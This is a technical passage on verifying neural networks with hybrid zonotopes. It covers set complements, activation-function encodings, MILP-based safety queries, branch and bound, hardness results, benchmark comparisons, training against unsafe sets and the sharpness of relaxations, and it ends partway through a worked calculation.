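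Finding δ means solving a linear program. Its optimality conditions are linear except for a few either-or conditions, which two binary factors per generator can express. The complement is the set of points that satisfy these conditions with δ ≥ 0, inside a bounded region chosen in advance. If a constrained zonotope in n dimensions has n_g generators and n_c equations, its complement has 9n_g + n_c + n + 1 continuous generators, 2n_g binary generators and 7n_g + n_c + 1 equations. A square has two generators and no equations, so its complement has 21 continuous generators, 4 binary generators and 15 equations. The general formula does not always give the smallest representation, since four rectangles also cover the region around a square, and two binary factors can combine them.

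The complement of a hybrid zonotope is the intersection of the complements of all its non-empty pieces, so its representation grows with the number of pieces. Checking that a reachable set lies inside a convex safe set avoids this, because only the safe set needs a complement. The condition δ ≥ 0 includes the boundary of the safe set in its complement, which makes the check slightly too strict. In the two-neuron example, the outputs fill [0, 1/2]. If that interval is the safe set, its computed complement within [-1, 2] is [-1, 0] together with [1/2, 2]. The outputs touch this complement at 0 and 1/2, so the check fails although the network is safe.

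With these operations, "and" becomes an intersection, "or" a union and "not" a complement. A hybrid zonotope can therefore represent any logical combination of linear inequalities in a bounded region, apart from boundary points. Logical rules between binary variables can also be written as linear inequalities. If p, q and r are 0 or 1, the inequalities r ≤ p, r ≤ q and r ≥ p + q - 1 make r equal to "p and q". *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition* (Siefert, Bird and colleagues, 2023) combines networks with such rules in a collision-avoidance system.

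Negation turns an enclosure into an inner approximation, because the complement of a set that is too large is too small. *CompCPZ* (2026), a method for robots that follow natural-language instructions, keeps both an inner and an outer set for every condition. To negate a condition, it takes the complement of each set and swaps their roles, so the complement of the outer set becomes the new inner set and vice versa.

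### Activation functions with corners and jumps

The graph of a continuous piecewise linear function with finitely many pieces is a finite union of polytopes over any bounded polytope of inputs, so a hybrid zonotope can represent it exactly. The common cases follow from the ReLU:

- A leaky ReLU has a small slope α for negative inputs. It equals αz + (1 - α)ReLU(z), so a linear map turns the graph of a ReLU into that of a leaky ReLU, and the size stays at (4, 1, 2).
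- Saturation limits a value to the range from 0 to C and equals ReLU(z) - ReLU(z - C). With z = x + 1/2 and C = 1/2, this is the two-neuron example.
- Max pooling outputs the largest of several values. Since max(p, q) = q + ReLU(p - q), the maximum of four values takes three comparisons and three binary factors. Its graph has only four affine pieces, so two would be enough.

Binarized networks, which restrict weights and activations to -1 and 1 to save memory, use the sign function instead. Take the convention that sign(0) = 1. On the range [-a, a], the formulas

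z = (a/2)(ξ + β) and h = β

describe the sign function with one continuous factor, one binary factor and no equations, which is less than a ReLU needs. For β = 1, z runs from 0 to a, and for β = -1 it runs from -a to 0.

Both ranges include zero, so at z = 0 the set contains both the correct output 1 and the incorrect output -1. No hybrid zonotope can avoid this, because points with z < 0 and h = -1 come arbitrarily close to (0, -1), and a hybrid zonotope contains its boundary. The representation is sound, since it contains every true pair (z, h), but it is not exact. For the network y = sign(x) on [0, 1], the only true output is 1. If -1 is unsafe, the verifier finds the apparent counterexample x = 0. Running the network on x = 0 shows that the counterexample is false, but does not prove that the network is safe.

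Several neurons that switch at the same input can make this worse. The network y = sign(x) + sign(-x) outputs 2 at x = 0 and 0 everywhere else. The representation allows each neuron to take either value at x = 0, so it also contains the output -2, which is not even a limit of the network's outputs as x approaches 0. The ReLU encoding also allows either state at zero, but this is harmless because a ReLU outputs 0 in both.

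In the later layers of a binarized network, adding 1 to a neuron's constant term restores exactness if its pre-activation can be exactly zero. The pre-activation is this constant plus a sum of terms equal to -1 or 1. Changing one term changes the sum by 2, so if zero is a possible value, all possible values are even. Adding 1 therefore removes the zero without changing the sign of any other value. This does not work in a first layer with real-valued inputs, where the pre-activation can take any value in a range, so the extra outputs remain at inputs where a pre-activation is exactly zero.

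### Combining many polytopes at once

Adding polytopes to a union one at a time with the full formula at least triples the number of factors at each step. *Hybrid zonotopes* notes that only factors with non-zero generators need slack factors. According to Siefert and colleagues, omitting the other slack factors reduces the growth to quadratic in the number of polytopes, while their own construction grows linearly.

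They start from a list of vertices v₁, v₂ and so on, and a table M with Mⱼᵢ = 1 if vertex j belongs to polytope i and 0 otherwise. Each vertex gets a weight λⱼ between 0 and 1, and each polytope gets a selector δᵢ that is 0 or 1. The set consists of the points Σⱼ λⱼvⱼ for which

Σⱼ λⱼ = 1, Σᵢ δᵢ = 1 and λⱼ ≤ Σᵢ Mⱼᵢδᵢ for every vertex j.

Exactly one selector equals 1. For a vertex outside the selected polytope, the last condition becomes λⱼ ≤ 0, so only the selected polytope's vertices can have positive weight, and their weighted averages make up that polytope. Substituting λⱼ = (1 + ξⱼ)/2 and δᵢ = (1 + βᵢ)/2 gives a hybrid zonotope, in which each inequality adds one slack factor. With n_v vertices and N polytopes, the hybrid zonotope has 2n_v continuous factors, N binary factors and n_v + 2 equality constraints.

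Changing M changes which polytopes the vertices form. From the three corners of a triangle, Siefert and colleagues obtain the corners alone, the outline, or the solid triangle. The corners and the outline each have size (6, 3, 5), and the solid triangle has size (6, 1, 5).

Glunt, Robbins and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp Hybrid Zonotopes*, also combine N sets in one step, but their formula works with generators and does not require vertices. They rescale the factors to run from 0 to 1, so a single inequality per set, which limits the sum of its factors, can force all of them to zero. The graph of the two-neuron example, with its three line segments, shows the difference in size:

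| Construction | Continuous generators | Binary generators | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One binary factor per neuron | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| Two successive unions, full formula | 23 | 2 | 20 |
| Two successive unions, fewer slack factors | 15 | 2 | 12 |
| Vertex construction | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| One-step union of Glunt and colleagues | 6 | 3 | 4 |

Every row except the top one assumes that the three segments are already known.

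### Smooth activations

The tanh function is curved on every interval, so the only convex pieces of its graph are single points, and finitely many points cannot make up the curve. A verifier therefore has to enclose the graph. PyRAT, by Lemesle and colleagues, encloses smooth activations one neuron at a time with plain zonotopes. Over the range [-4, 4], even the best parallelogram with vertical sides around tanh allows a vertical error of about 0.41 in each direction.

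Siefert and colleagues replace the curve with straight segments between points on it, then add an interval [a, b] that covers the difference between the function and the segments. Their example is sin(x) on [-4, 4] with 21 evenly spaced points. The vertex construction represents the 20 segments with a hybrid zonotope of size (42, 20, 23), and the interval adds one continuous generator. The standard error bound for linear interpolation is w²/8 times the largest second derivative, where w is the segment width. Here w = 0.4, so the error is at most 0.02.

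The interval must contain the function minus its approximation. The formulas that Siefert and colleagues give for a and b instead subtract the function from its approximation, which could make the enclosure unsound. For x², the segments lie above the curve, so the interval must extend downwards, but the printed formulas extend it upwards.

The bound falls with the square of the number of segments. For tanh on [-4, 4], where the second derivative is at most about 0.77, the figures for one neuron are:

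| Segments | Largest error | Continuous generators | Binary generators | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.062 | 23 | 10 | 13 |
| 20 | 0.015 | 43 | 20 | 23 |
| 40 | 0.004 | 83 | 40 | 43 |

Doubling the number of segments divides the error by four but doubles the number of binary factors. With 20 segments per neuron, a network of 300 tanh neurons would need 6,000 binary factors, compared with at most 300 for a ReLU network of the same size. Encoding the segments with binary codes would reduce the 6,000 to 1,500.

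Intersections and linear maps preserve enclosure, so enclosing every neuron produces an enclosure of the whole network.

Functions of two variables are more expensive if the segments become triangles. To approximate the product xy for x and y in [-1, 1] with an error of at most 0.0025, a regular grid needs 441 points and 800 triangles. Siefert and colleagues avoid the grid by using the identity

xy = ((x + y)² - (x - y)²)/4,

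which contains only squares of single quantities. Approximating each square with 20 segments on [-2, 2] gives the same error bound with 40 binary factors instead of 800. They apply similar identities to quotients and powers.

Another option is to allow curved pieces. *Hybrid Polynomial Zonotopes* (2025) adds polynomial terms to the generators of a hybrid zonotope. *CompCPZ* relates factors through polynomial equations, which can describe ellipsoids. These equations can also replace binary factors, because s(s - 1) = 0 has only the solutions 0 and 1.

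### Comparison with plain MILP encodings

In 2017, Tjeng and co-authors published an MILP encoding for verifying ReLU networks. For an unstable neuron with bounds l and u, it uses a variable a that is 0 or 1 and the inequalities

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ ua and h ≤ z - l(1 - a).

With a = 1 they force h = z, and with a = 0 they force h = 0.

This encoding converts directly into a hybrid zonotope. Writing h = (u/2)(1 + ξ) keeps h between 0 and u, so only the other three inequalities need a slack factor and an equation each. The neuron therefore takes four continuous factors, one binary factor and three equations, as in the graph construction of Ortiz and colleagues. Conversely, the conditions that define a hybrid zonotope are the constraints of an MILP. Both formalisms describe the same sets, so hybrid zonotopes do not make any new network representable.

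Hybrid zonotopes add a formula for each set operation, such as finding all inputs that lead to a given set of outputs. For the two-neuron network and the outputs [0.4, 0.5], a generalized intersection of the graph with this interval has size (10, 2, 7). Keeping only the x coordinate gives the set of inputs, [-0.1, 1], without solving an optimisation problem. An MILP solver could find the end points, but in higher dimensions a few optimal values do not determine the whole set. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2023) applies the same idea to a linear system with a ReLU controller and gives a formula for the exact set of states from which the system reaches a target set in one step.

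Reusing a network's graph for a new input set is a smaller advantage, because the constraints of an MILP model can also be reused. The bounds l and u stay valid for any input set inside the original one, and a user can add constraints for the new inputs. With hybrid zonotopes, the same formula works for every input set, including non-convex ones.

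## Computing safety bounds from a hybrid zonotope

Building a hybrid zonotope takes only matrix operations, but a verifier cannot read the network's possible outputs directly from the matrices. It has to search for factors that satisfy the equations, and because some factors are binary, this search is an MILP. Lemesle and colleagues describe this as transferring the complexity of verification to the MILP solver.

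### Three queries

Suppose that the reachable set consists of the outputs y = c + Gξ + Hβ with Aξ + Bβ = b. The largest value of a linear function a·y over this set is the solution of

maximise a·(c + Gξ + Hβ)

subject to Aξ + Bβ = b, every entry of ξ in [-1, 1] and every entry of β in {-1, 1}.

Minimising the same expression gives the smallest value. In the two-neuron example, the maximum of y = 0.25 + 0.75ξ₂ - 0.5ξ₆ subject to the six equations is 0.5, and the minimum is 0. Bounding m outputs from above and below takes 2m MILPs. A robustness check with ten classes takes nine MILPs, one for the difference between each wrong class's score and the correct class's score.

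The emptiness query has the same constraints but nothing to maximise. The solver looks for any ξ and β that satisfy them, and the set is empty if there are none.

To test for intersection with an unsafe set U, the verifier combines the two sets and checks whether the result is empty. If U consists of the points c′ + G′ξ′ + H′β′ with A′ξ′ + B′β′ = b′, the solver looks for factors of both sets that satisfy both systems of equations and

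c + Gξ + Hβ = c′ + G′ξ′ + H′β′.

The network is safe exactly when there is no solution. In the two-neuron example, suppose that outputs from 0.75 to 2 are unsafe. Then U is the set of points 1.375 + 0.625ξ₁₀, and the additional equation is

0.75ξ₂ - 0.5ξ₆ - 0.625ξ₁₀ = 1.125,

which no permitted factors satisfy. If the unsafe outputs start at 0.4 instead, there are solutions, and the value of ξ₁ in any of them is an unsafe input. An intersection query can stop at the first solution, whereas maximising y also shows the safety margin, which is 0.25 for the threshold of 0.75.

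These answers are exact only if the solver's arithmetic is exact. MILP solvers accept small errors in binary variables, and a large pre-activation range magnifies them. In the encoding of Ortiz and colleagues, a neuron with range [-a, a] is inactive when β = -1. If the solver accepts β = -1 + δ, the equations allow the neuron to output up to aδ/2. With a = 1,000 and δ = 0.00001, that is 0.005 instead of 0. Tight ranges therefore reduce the error, even though they don't change the set that the equations describe.

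### Containment in a safe set

If linear inequalities aᵢ·y ≤ bᵢ describe the safe outputs, the reachable set is safe exactly when the maximum of each aᵢ·y over it is at most bᵢ. Checking this takes one MILP per inequality. In the two-neuron example, solving two MILPs shows that all outputs lie in [0, 1/2]. The complement test failed here because the outputs touch the boundary of the safe set.

This method requires a list of the safe set's faces, which can be very long if generators define the set. Koeln and colleagues give the example of a random three-dimensional zonotope with 200 generators and 39,800 faces. The formula in *Hybrid zonotopes* gives 400 binary generators for the complement of such a zonotope. A verifier can therefore choose between solving 39,800 smaller MILPs and solving one MILP with 400 additional binary variables.

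There is a cheaper test if both sets are plain zonotopes. To show that the zonotope with centre c and generators G lies inside the one with centre c′ and generators G′, look for a matrix Γ and a vector γ with

G = G′Γ and c - c′ = G′γ,

such that in each row the absolute values of the entries of Γ and γ add up to at most 1. Every point c + Gξ then equals c′ + G′(γ + Γξ), and the entries of γ + Γξ lie between -1 and 1. Finding Γ and γ is an LP. Koeln and colleagues call a linear condition of this kind necessary but not sufficient, but the argument above shows that this one is sufficient. It is not necessary in general, and the exact problem is co-NP-complete.

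If the safe set is non-convex, the verifier has to test whether the output set intersects the safe set's complement, because bounds on the output can miss unsafe values between them. Suppose that the safe outputs are [0, 0.1] and [0.4, 0.5]. The smallest and largest outputs of the two-neuron network, 0 and 0.5, are both safe, but the network also outputs 0.25, which is unsafe. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (Chung and Kousik, 2025) applies this test to a safe region made of two overlapping or adjoining convex pieces in the plane. The complement of that region within a large box has 84 continuous generators, 22 binary generators and 60 equations.

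Chung and Kousik suggest enlarging the safe set by a small ε before taking the complement, so that outputs that only touch the boundary don't cause a failure. A successful test then proves only that the outputs lie in the enlarged set. With ε = 0.01, the two-neuron network passes for the safe set [0, 0.5], but it would also pass for [0, 0.495], which its outputs slightly exceed. Shrinking the original safe set by ε first would avoid this problem.

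### Branch and bound on the two-neuron example

MILP solvers use branch and bound to avoid trying every combination of binary values. They begin by letting every binary factor take any value in [-1, 1], which turns the MILP into an LP. In the encoding with separate bounds l and u, this replaces the graph of each neuron with its triangle relaxation. For the two-neuron example, the LPs therefore give the same range as the constrained zonotope, [-0.25, 0.75].

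Consider the search for the largest output. The first LP gives an upper bound of 0.75, which it reaches at x = 0. Running the network there gives 0.5, so the true maximum lies between 0.5 and 0.75. To narrow this gap, the solver fixes one binary factor at -1 and then at 1, and solves an LP for each case. Suppose it chooses β₂, which decides the sign of x:

- If β₂ = -1, then x ≤ 0 and h₂ = 0, so y = h₁. The first neuron's triangle allows h₁ to reach 0.75(x + 1), so y ranges over [0, 0.75].
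- If β₂ = 1, then x ≥ 0 and h₂ = x. The triangle allows h₁ to range from x + 1/2 to 0.75(x + 1), so y ranges over [0.5, 0.75].

Together the branches cover [0, 0.75]. The lower bound is now exact, but the upper bound has not improved. The solver has to fix β₁ as well, which produces the three possible activation patterns and one empty case. By then it has solved seven LPs in total.

The upper bound stays at 0.75 because the first neuron's triangle still uses the original bounds, -1/2 and 3/2. But for x ≤ 0, the pre-activation x + 1/2 is at most 1/2. With l = -1/2 and u = 1/2, the upper edge of the triangle becomes 0.5(x + 1), so y is at most 0.5. For x ≥ 0, the pre-activation is at least 1/2, so the first neuron is stable and y is exactly 0.5. Recomputing the bounds in each branch gives the exact range [0, 0.5] after one decision.

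The result also depends on which neuron the solver chooses first:

| First decision | Output range with fixed bounds | Output range with recomputed bounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | [-0.25, 0.75] | [-0.25, 0.75] |
| Sign of x | [0, 0.75] | [0, 0.5] |
| Sign of x + 1/2 | [-0.25, 0.5] | [0, 0.5] |

Deciding the sign of x + 1/2 with fixed bounds determines the maximum but leaves the minimum at -0.25. If we use recomputed bounds, either decision determines both the maximum and the minimum.

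A general MILP solver receives the bounds l and u only as coefficients, such as 0.75 and 0.25 in the equation 0.75ξ₂ + 0.25ξ₃ = ξ₁. It can narrow the ranges of the variables as it branches, but it does not normally rebuild the encoding with new coefficients. A dedicated neural network verifier can propagate each branching decision through the network again and recompute l and u. In a deep network, one decision may stabilise many later neurons.

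PyRAT repeats its analysis after each decision about a ReLU. To choose the next neuron, it estimates how strongly each one affects the output and how much fixing its state would change its relaxation. Lemesle and colleagues point out that this estimate ignores the effect on other neurons, which may also become stable or more precise. PyRAT can instead split the range of an input. In the two-neuron example, splitting the input at zero is the same as deciding the sign of x. With many inputs, the verifier may have to split several of them to gain any precision, and the number of parts grows exponentially.

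Neither kind of search has to finish. The largest upper bound among the unfinished branches is valid at any time, so a verifier can stop once this bound falls below the safety threshold.

### What the hardness results imply

Checking whether a hybrid zonotope is empty is NP-complete. Encoding a ReLU network as a hybrid zonotope takes polynomial time, so a polynomial-time algorithm for this check would also verify ReLU networks in polynomial time.

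Many controllers have only a few inputs, which might seem to make verification easier. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, study how the difficulty depends on the number of inputs d. They give an algorithm that enumerates the activation regions and solves LPs on each, in time

n^((ℓ - 1)d) · poly(N),

where ℓ - 1 is the number of hidden layers, n is the largest number of neurons in a layer, N is the length of the problem's description and poly(N) is a polynomial in N. For a fixed depth and number of inputs, this is polynomial, but the exponent grows with both.

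In 2025, Froese and co-authors posed as an open problem whether a better algorithm could confine the effect of d to a separate factor, so that the exponent of n no longer depends on it. The 2026 paper shows that no algorithm can do this under standard complexity assumptions, even for networks with one hidden layer. A stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, states that no algorithm solves the satisfiability problem 3-SAT in time 2^o(n), where n here is the number of variables. This hypothesis implies that the exponent in the running time must grow at least in proportion to d when the depth is fixed, and at least in proportion to ℓ when d is fixed. Deciding whether a network ever has a positive output is NP-hard even with a single input if the depth is unlimited.

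The proof for one hidden layer starts from the problem of choosing one vertex of each colour in a k-coloured graph so that an edge joins every chosen pair. Froese and colleagues build a network with k inputs, each of which encodes the choice for one colour. They number the vertices so that no two pairs have the same sum, which lets hidden neurons detect an edge from the sum of two inputs. The network's largest output is k + k(k - 1)/2 if such a choice exists and at least 1 less if it does not. For four colours, a verifier that can tell whether the maximum is 10 or at most 9 therefore solves the graph problem.

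Encoding a network as a hybrid zonotope doesn't remove this difficulty, because the encoding has the same number of inputs as the network and only polynomial size. Restricting the inputs to a bounded domain doesn't help either. If a network has a positive output, it has one at an input whose coordinates need only polynomially many digits, so a suitable box can include that input. Froese and colleagues prove that even approximating the maximum output within any fixed multiplicative factor is NP-hard.

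However, these results describe the hardest networks, and a particular trained network may be much easier. For an ACAS Xu network, with 5 inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, n^((ℓ - 1)d) is about 10^51, but Bak and colleagues found only 338,600 activation patterns when checking one property of such a network. The results also do not rule out fast verification when few neurons are unstable, because few activation patterns can then occur, whatever the number of inputs.

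### A test on handwritten digits

Ortiz and colleagues used output bounds to study a network that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. It has 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 5 neurons and one output. They trained it on 13,007 images to output 1 for the digit 1 and -1 for the digit 7. It classified 99.5% of 2,163 test images correctly.

For each digit, the input set is a box around the average image, in which each pixel can vary by up to α times its standard deviation across the images of that digit. Two MILPs give the exact smallest and largest outputs for each α. The output ranges widen as α grows, and at about α = 0.3 the network misclassifies some images in the boxes. Ortiz and colleagues show sample images from the box around the average 7 at this α, and people can still recognise them as 7s.

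High test accuracy therefore did not guarantee correct answers throughout a fairly small region. But the box lets every pixel vary independently, so it includes patterns unlike handwriting. The samples are random points in the box, and the network does not necessarily misclassify them. The average image is not a real digit from the dataset, so the result does not measure the network's robustness around any particular image.

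The test shows that the method can give exact bounds for a network with hundreds of inputs, but it provides little evidence about larger networks. With 10 hidden neurons, there are at most 1,024 combinations of binary values, so solving an LP for each would also be feasible. Ortiz and colleagues do not report running times.

### What current software can handle

The zonoLAB toolbox has a function that builds the hybrid zonotope of a ReLU network from its weights, biases and input set. The user supplies one range [-a, a] for all neurons. Koeln and colleagues demonstrate the function on the 40-neuron function-approximation network but do not compare it with other verifiers.

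Lemesle and colleagues provide a more direct test because PyRAT includes plain, constrained and hybrid zonotopes. They ran all methods on a single thread. The table shows how many properties each method proved safe and its total time for the benchmark, but leaves out counterexamples.

| Benchmark | Hybrid zonotope | Constrained zonotope, no splitting | Constrained zonotope, ReLU splitting | Constrained zonotope, input splitting |
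|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mooring lines, 4 properties | 4 in 6 s | 0 in 0.2 s | 4 in 95 s | 4 in 140 s |
| LinearizeNN, 60 properties | 11 in 3,182 s | 10 in 52 s | 19 in 2,521 s | 58 in 192 s |
| ACAS Xu, 186 properties | 22 in 18,184 s | 42 in 137 s | 83 in 11,022 s | 138 in 2,921 s |
| CIFAR-100 images, 100 properties | Timed out on all | 8 in 262 s | 32 in 6,277 s | 8 in 8,216 s |

The mooring-line network detects failures in the lines that hold offshore platforms in place. It has 7 inputs and three hidden layers of 25 neurons. The input sets are large, and 60% to 100% of the neurons are unstable. The hybrid zonotope solved all four properties about 15 times as fast as the best splitting method. For one property, splitting the inputs required 10,113 analyses with plain zonotopes and 2,967 with constrained zonotopes, while splitting ReLUs required 1,067.

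This advantage disappears on the larger benchmarks. LinearizeNN has only 4 inputs but up to 500 unstable neurons, and ACAS Xu has 5 inputs. On both, splitting the few inputs works much better than giving the whole problem to an MILP solver. The hybrid zonotope averaged 53 seconds on LinearizeNN, close to the 60-second limit, and 98 seconds on ACAS Xu, close to the 116-second limit. Lemesle and colleagues concluded in September 2025 that their hybrid domain "only scale[s] on small networks for now".

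On ACAS Xu, the exact representation proved fewer properties than a constrained zonotope without splitting because the solver ran out of time. In principle, a verifier could still use the solver's best bound at the time limit. If the first LP has finished and both methods use equally tight pre-activation bounds, this bound is at least as good as the one from the triangle relaxation. Using it might recover many of the missing proofs.

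The strongest results at VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, came from tools that combine fast bound propagation with branching. α-β-CROWN, which propagates linear bounds through the network and splits unstable ReLUs, won every year from 2021 to 2024. PyRAT came third in 2023 and second in 2024, when it had about 500 more timeouts than α-β-CROWN, 400 of them on safe properties. Lemesle and colleagues found that PyRAT did particularly well on problems with few inputs but fell behind on problems such as CIFAR-100, where it has to split ReLUs. The competition's networks are much larger than those that hybrid zonotopes can handle. For example, the CIFAR-100 network in the table has 2.5 million parameters.

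### Training a network to avoid an unsafe set

If verification shows that a network is unsafe, its developers have to change the weights. They could train it on the counterexamples, but correcting the output for one input can make another input unsafe. They could instead turn the intersection query into a loss function and train the network to reduce it for the whole input set at once.

*Constrained Feedforward Neural Network Training via Reachability Analysis* (Chung, Dai and colleagues, 2021) splits the reachable set into one constrained zonotope per activation pattern and intersects each with the unsafe set. The minimum v from the emptiness LP measures how close each intersection is to being empty, so 1 - v can serve as a loss. A negative loss means the intersection is empty. Differentiating the LP's optimality conditions shows how to change the network's weights to reduce the loss.

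They tested the method on a network with two inputs, ten hidden neurons and two outputs, which had to approximate

f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁² + sin x₂, x₂² + sin x₁)

for inputs between -1 and 1. The unsafe set was the square in which both outputs lie between 1 and 2. Training with the safety loss kept the outputs out of this square but took about five hours, compared with half a second for ordinary training. The approximation error rose from 0.0039 to 0.0127. Some increase was unavoidable because the target function itself enters the unsafe square. At (1, 1), for example, both of its values are about 1.84.

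Chung and Kousik replaced the list of constrained zonotopes with a single hybrid zonotope. They also changed the meaning of the loss by scaling only the factors of the input set:

minimise r

subject to the equations of the intersection, |ξᵢ| ≤ r for the chosen input factors, |ξⱼ| ≤ 1 for all other continuous factors, and β in {-1, 1}.

The solution r* is the smallest scale at which the input set leads to an unsafe output. The network is safe if r* exceeds 1, so the loss is 1 - r*. In the two-neuron example, suppose outputs of at most 0.1 are unsafe. The network produces them for x ≤ -0.4, so r* = 0.4 and the loss is 0.6. Raising the constant in the first neuron from 0.5 to 0.6 moves this limit to x = -0.5 and reduces the loss to 0.5. The network becomes safe when the constant exceeds 1.1.

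The exact loss does not always give a useful gradient. If outputs of at least 0.4 are unsafe instead, even the centre of the input set, x = 0, gives an unsafe output. Then r* = 0 and stays 0 under small changes to the weights, so its gradient is zero. An MILP's solution can also change abruptly when a different combination of binary values becomes optimal.

Chung and Kousik therefore compute gradients from an LP that lets the binary factors vary continuously. A logarithmic penalty keeps the LP's solution away from the variables' limits, so that it changes smoothly with the weights. This surrogate can be much more pessimistic than the exact loss. In the example with unsafe outputs of at most 0.1, the triangles allow an output of 0 at x = 0, so the LP without the penalty gives r = 0 instead of 0.4. Chung and Kousik solve the exact emptiness MILP every five iterations and stop training as soon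 as it proves safety.

They compared the two methods on the function and unsafe square from 2021, starting with networks that ordinary training had already fitted to the function:

| Neurons in hidden layers | Total time, 2021 method | Total time, hybrid zonotope | Time per training iteration, hybrid zonotope | Time per exact check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7 s | 0.08 s | 0.003 s | 0.004 s |
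| 20 | 1,598 s | 0.11 s | 0.011 s | 0.007 s |
| 30 | Timed out | 0.11 s | 0.025 s | 0.008 s |
| 120 | Not reported | 11.0 s | 1.2 s | 0.10 s |
| 240 | Not reported | 47.9 s | 11.9 s | 0.32 s |
| 80 + 80 + 80 | Not reported | 48.7 s | 11.8 s | 1.40 s |

The hybrid zonotope removed the exponential growth that made the earlier method impractical at 30 neurons. The comparison measures only how quickly training moves the outputs out of the unsafe square, not how well the safe networks still fit the function, because neither method included the approximation error in this experiment. Chung and Kousik also ran each case only once.

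The exact checks were surprisingly fast, given that hybrid zonotopes performed poorly on ACAS Xu networks with 300 neurons. The small number of inputs probably helps. A network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 240 neurons has at most 28,921 full-dimensional activation regions, compared with 2^240 combinations of binary values. With the same number of neurons in three layers, the check took more than four times as long.

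For the largest networks, computing the gradient took nearly all the training time (97.9% at 240 neurons), because it requires matrix operations whose running time grows with the cube of the representation's size. Chung and Kousik suggest checking larger networks more often, since an extra check takes much less time than an unnecessary training iteration. The check does not have to use a hybrid zonotope, so a faster verifier could replace the MILP without changing how training computes its gradients.

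## How tight the set is when its binary variables are relaxed

Branch and bound begins by letting every binary factor take any value in [-1, 1]. This turns the hybrid zonotope into a constrained zonotope, its convex relaxation. The relaxation is convex and contains the original set, so it also contains the convex hull, the smallest convex set containing the original. It may be larger than the hull, and the solver then has to search to exclude the extra points.

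The convex hull depends only on the set, but the relaxation also depends on how the matrices describe the set. In the two-neuron example, y = ReLU(x + 1/2) - ReLU(x), the outputs fill the interval [0, 1/2]. The formula y = 1/4 + ξ/4 describes this interval without binary factors, so its relaxation is the interval itself. The network's graph describes the same interval with nine continuous and two binary factors, and its relaxation is [-1/4, 3/4]. A hybrid zonotope is sharp if its relaxation equals its convex hull, so only the first description is sharp. Glunt and colleagues trace the formal definition to Jeroslow and Lowe's 1984 paper on integer programming.

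### Why sharpness speeds up the search

A linear function has the same maximum over a set as over its convex hull. If a representation is sharp, the first LP gives the exact maximum, and a verifier that only needs a bound can stop there. In the two-neuron example, this would avoid the branching that took seven LPs. A tighter relaxation helps even if it is not sharp, because the solver can discard a branch once its upper bound falls below the safety threshold.

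*Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) defines two properties stronger than sharpness. A representation is hereditarily sharp if it stays sharp whenever the solver fixes some of the binary variables, so the bounds are exact in every branch. It is ideal if the binary variables have permitted values at every corner of the relaxation in the space of all the variables. Many LP solvers return a corner, so an ideal representation can yield an actual point of the set along with the exact maximum.

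Even when the set is sharp, one LP cannot settle every safety question. For the two-interval input set considered earlier, the only outputs are 0 and 1/2, but a sharp relaxation also contains every value between them, so the LP cannot rule out an unsafe value in that range.

### The graph of one ReLU is sharp

On [-a, a], the construction of Ortiz and colleagues gives the graph of one ReLU the coordinates

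z = (a/2)(ξ₁ + ξ₂) and h = (a/2)(1 + ξ₁),

with the equations ξ₁ - ξ₃ = β - 1 and ξ₂ - ξ₄ = β + 1. Now let β take any value in [-1, 1]. Since ξ₃ cannot exceed 1, the first equation requires ξ₁ ≤ β. Since ξ₄ cannot be less than -1, the second requires ξ₂ ≥ β. The other limits on ξ₃ and ξ₄ hold automatically, which leaves

-1 ≤ ξ₁ ≤ β ≤ ξ₂ ≤ 1.

A suitable β exists whenever ξ₁ ≤ ξ₂, so the permitted pairs (ξ₁, ξ₂) form a triangle with corners (-1, -1), (-1, 1) and (1, 1). The coordinate formulas map these corners to (-a, 0), (0, 0) and (a, a), which all lie on the graph. The relaxation is therefore the convex hull of the graph, so the representation is sharp.

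It is also ideal, because β is -1 or 1 at every corner of the region that the chain of inequalities describes. The same argument works with separate pre-activation bounds l and u.

### Linking neurons loses sharpness

Intersecting two sharp sets can produce a set that is not sharp. For example, the set {-1, 1}, written as x = β, and the single point {0} are both sharp. Intersecting them adds the equation β = 0, which no binary value satisfies, so the intersection is empty. The relaxation allows β = 0, so it contains the point 0.

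Robbins, Thompson and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hybrid System Planning using a Mixed-Integer ADMM Heuristic and Hybrid Zonotopes* that relaxing an intersection gives the same set as intersecting the two relaxations. Convex hulls do not have this property, because the intersection of two hulls can contain points outside the hull of the intersection. Generalized intersections link every neuron to its inputs in a network's graph, and the set can lose sharpness at each one.

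Two copies of the same neuron are enough to show this. Let h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(x) for x in [-1, 1]. The outputs are always equal, so the pairs (h₁, h₂) form the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which is its own convex hull. In the relaxation, each output only has to lie in its own triangle at the shared x:

max(0, x) ≤ hᵢ ≤ (x + 1)/2.

At x = 0, the relaxation lets each output take any value from 0 to 1/2, regardless of the other. Over all x, the relaxed set of pairs (h₁, h₂) is the quadrilateral with corners (0, 0), (1/2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1/2). The difference h₁ - h₂ is always 0 in the network, but it ranges from -1/2 to 1/2 in the relaxation.

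The relaxation of a single neuron can also fail to be sharp if the neuron has several inputs, as with ReLU(x₁ + x₂) earlier. Anderson and colleagues give a similar example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ - 1.5) with both inputs in [0, 1]. The convex hull of the graph satisfies h ≤ 0.5x₂, so the output at (1, 0) must be 0, but the triangle allows 0.25. The error can grow with the number of inputs. For the ReLU of a sum of n inputs between -γ and γ, with n even, the triangle allows an output of nγ/2 when the inputs alternate between γ and -γ, while the convex hull allows only 0.

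### Testing a convex hull claim

Zhang and Xu (2022, Theorem 2) made a stronger claim about their union-based algorithm, which splits the current set at each unstable neuron and then rejoins the two parts. They claimed that relaxing the binary factors of any reachable set from this algorithm gives that set's convex hull. If this is true, one LP would be enough to compute any linear bound on the network. This would not contradict the hardness results, because the algorithm's sets can be exponentially large.

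The two identical neurons provide a test. The following calculation does not come from a published source.

1. The affine map sends the input interval to the segment of pre-activations from (-1, -1) to (1, 1).
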